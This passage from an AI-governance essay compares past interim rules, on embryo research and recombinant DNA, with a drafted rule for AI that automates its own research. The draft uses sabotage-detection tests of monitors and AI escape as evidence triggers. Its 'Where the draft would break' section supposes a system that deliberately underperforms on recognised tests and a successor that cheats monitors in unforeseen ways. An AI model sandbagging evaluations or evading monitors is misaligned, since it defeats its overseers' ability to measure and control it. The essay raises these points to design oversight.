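| Part | Embryo research | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Human embryos kept outside the body | Two kinds of experiment at first; all such work in the city during Cambridge's suspension |
| Interim rule | Stop by day 14 | A pause, then precautions matched to the danger |
| Expiry or review date | None | A conference within a year; a fixed period in Cambridge |
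| Evidence that reopens it | None specified | Studies of the hazards, with no agreed test |
| Who may reopen it | Each legislature; the scientific society for its own guidelines | Scientists, then the NIH and the city |
| Burden of proof | On those who want to go further | On the laboratories |

Both precedents were weakest in how they handled evidence. Rawls thought an agreement on justice would be worthless unless people also agreed on how to assess evidence, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether anyone was complying. For AI, Ana and Ben would have to choose the tests before they knew the results. Otherwise each could reject an unwelcome result by finding fault with the test.

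Who can reopen a rule matters as much as when it can be reopened. If only developers can request a review, the rule will probably loosen over time, because people who want it tighter cannot request one. Abiri wants reviews to have published deadlines, access to the relevant information and the power to correct the rule itself as well as a particular decision.

### A draft for automated AI research

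Suppose Congress wanted a threshold for AI that builds its own successors, the strongest candidate for a common limit. The figures here are illustrative, but the clauses could read like this:

1. **Scope.** The rule covers any AI system that completes at least 15 of 40 secret research projects without human help. Each would take a skilled researcher about a month. An independent testing body chooses the projects and gives the system every tool its developer uses.
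2. **Interim rule.** A developer may use a covered system to design or train a successor only if a named person approves each large experiment and an outside evaluator can halt the work. The rule doesn't restrict sales, medical research or safety research.
3. **Dates.** The rule lasts 18 months. The testing body reports after 12, and Congress then votes to renew, loosen or tighten the rule. If Congress doesn't vote in time, the rule continues for six months and then ends.
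4. **Evidence.** Either of two events brings the vote forward. One is that monitoring tools at two developers each catch all 300 acts of sabotage that an outside team has hidden in a system's work. The other is that a covered system escapes its developer's control.
5. **Who may reopen it.** A developer, the testing body, the government or a citizens' assembly may ask an independent panel to confirm that such an event has happened. The panel must answer within 30 days and publish its reasons.
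6. **Burden of proof.** A developer that wants to go beyond the rule must show that its safeguards work. Anyone who wants to renew the rule must show that the danger remains.

The text would also record, as a contested question, whether anyone should ever build superintelligence, with a statement from each side.

The cut-off of 15 projects is a compromise between missing capable systems and covering weaker ones. Suppose legislators want to catch systems that can do half of all such projects. If the results on different projects are independent, a system with exactly that ability would score below 20 about 44% of the time, so a cut-off of 20 would miss it far too often. A cut-off of 15 would miss it only 4% of the time, but would also wrongly cover about 5% of systems that can do only a quarter of the projects. Ben cares more about the misses and Ana about the false alarms, but they can bargain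 over the cut-off without discussing the future of humanity.

The figure of 300 acts of sabotage has a similar basis. A monitor that missed 1 in 100 would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of catching all 300, so catching them all would be good evidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100.

Ana could accept this draft because people could continue AI research, her side could pass the test, and nobody could extend the rule without giving reasons. Ben could accept it because it restricts the route to superintelligence he fears most and doesn't commit him to anything afterwards. If Congress set the threshold a little above what current systems can do, the rule would barely restrict developers at first, just as the 14-day limit barely restricted embryologists in 1984.

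### Where the draft would break

A system that recognised the test might deliberately do badly. A developer could also divide the work among several systems that each scored below 15, unless the testing body examined them together. The evidence about monitors has a more basic weakness, because it covers only the kinds of sabotage that the outside team thought of, and a much more capable successor might cheat in other ways.

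The rule Ben agreed to could also fail to prevent what he feared. Human researchers with good tools might reach superintelligence within the 18 months without fully automating AI research.

Foreign developers would put more strain on the agreement. If a Chinese company ignored a similar limit, Ana's side would demand a right to leave whenever a rival cheats, which would turn the settlement into a truce. Truces can still be useful. Stix and Maas praise the scientists who helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences. The treaty provided for a review every five years and let either side leave with six months' notice. It lasted 30 years, until the United States, no longer facing an equal rival, withdrew in 2002. Rawls's test implies that truces end this way when the balance of power changes.

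### Who gains while everyone waits

No interim rule is neutral. Every month the draft is in force, Ben gets most of what he wants, and a developer slightly behind the leader has time to catch up. But having no rule until people agree favours Ana and the leading developer. The fair comparison is between what each side would lose by waiting and what each would lose by going ahead with the draft.

Suppose Ana expects superintelligence to prevent 10 million deaths a year, roughly a sixth of the total, and the rule delays it by six months. The delay would then lead to 5 million deaths that superintelligence would have prevented. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.06 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,600. Ana might well believe that it would, since a disaster would also destroy the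 future she hopes for. On the same assumptions, a ten-year delay would lead to 100 million deaths and would have to cut the risk by more than 1.2 percentage points. Someone as hopeful as Ana can therefore accept a short delay for her own reasons much more easily than a long one, and someone who thinks a catastrophe is almost impossible has no reason to accept either.

History gives people reason to distrust temporary rules. Britain's income tax still expires every April, and Parliament has renewed it every year since 1842. But expiry dates sometimes work. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave several new surveillance powers an end date and renewed them repeatedly, but in March 2020 it failed to agree on another renewal and three of them lapsed. The draft's sixth clause makes renewal harder by requiring evidence of continuing danger, though a majority that wanted to renew the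 rule could always find some.

### When there is nothing to split

Sunstein says that people who lose under an incompletely theorized agreement "lose a decision, but not the world". They can try again because nobody has rejected their deepest beliefs. This reassurance fails for Ben once a developer builds superintelligence, because he may have no later vote to win. The members of Warnock's committee who opposed all embryo research also got nothing they could regard as a compromise, because scientists could still destroy an embryo on day 13. But they could keep campaigning, and a later Parliament could still ban the research.

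A ban on superintelligence is easier to reverse than superintelligence itself, which is a good reason to put the heavier burden of proof on those who want to build it. But a ban would not satisfy Ana, who counts against it the patients who would die while it lasts. A long reflection would not satisfy both of them either, because Ben would want it never to end.

Their conflict reappears in the draft's third clause, under which the rule lapses if Congress misses the deadline. A developer could then take an irreversible step that nobody voted to allow. Congress could remove that danger by keeping the rule in force until it voted otherwise, but if it deadlocked, fully automated AI research would stay banned indefinitely even though it never decided on an indefinite ban. Either default gives one side what it wants when legislators do nothing, so Ana and Ben would have to settle the clause by the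 kind of vote Waldron defends, which one of them would lose.
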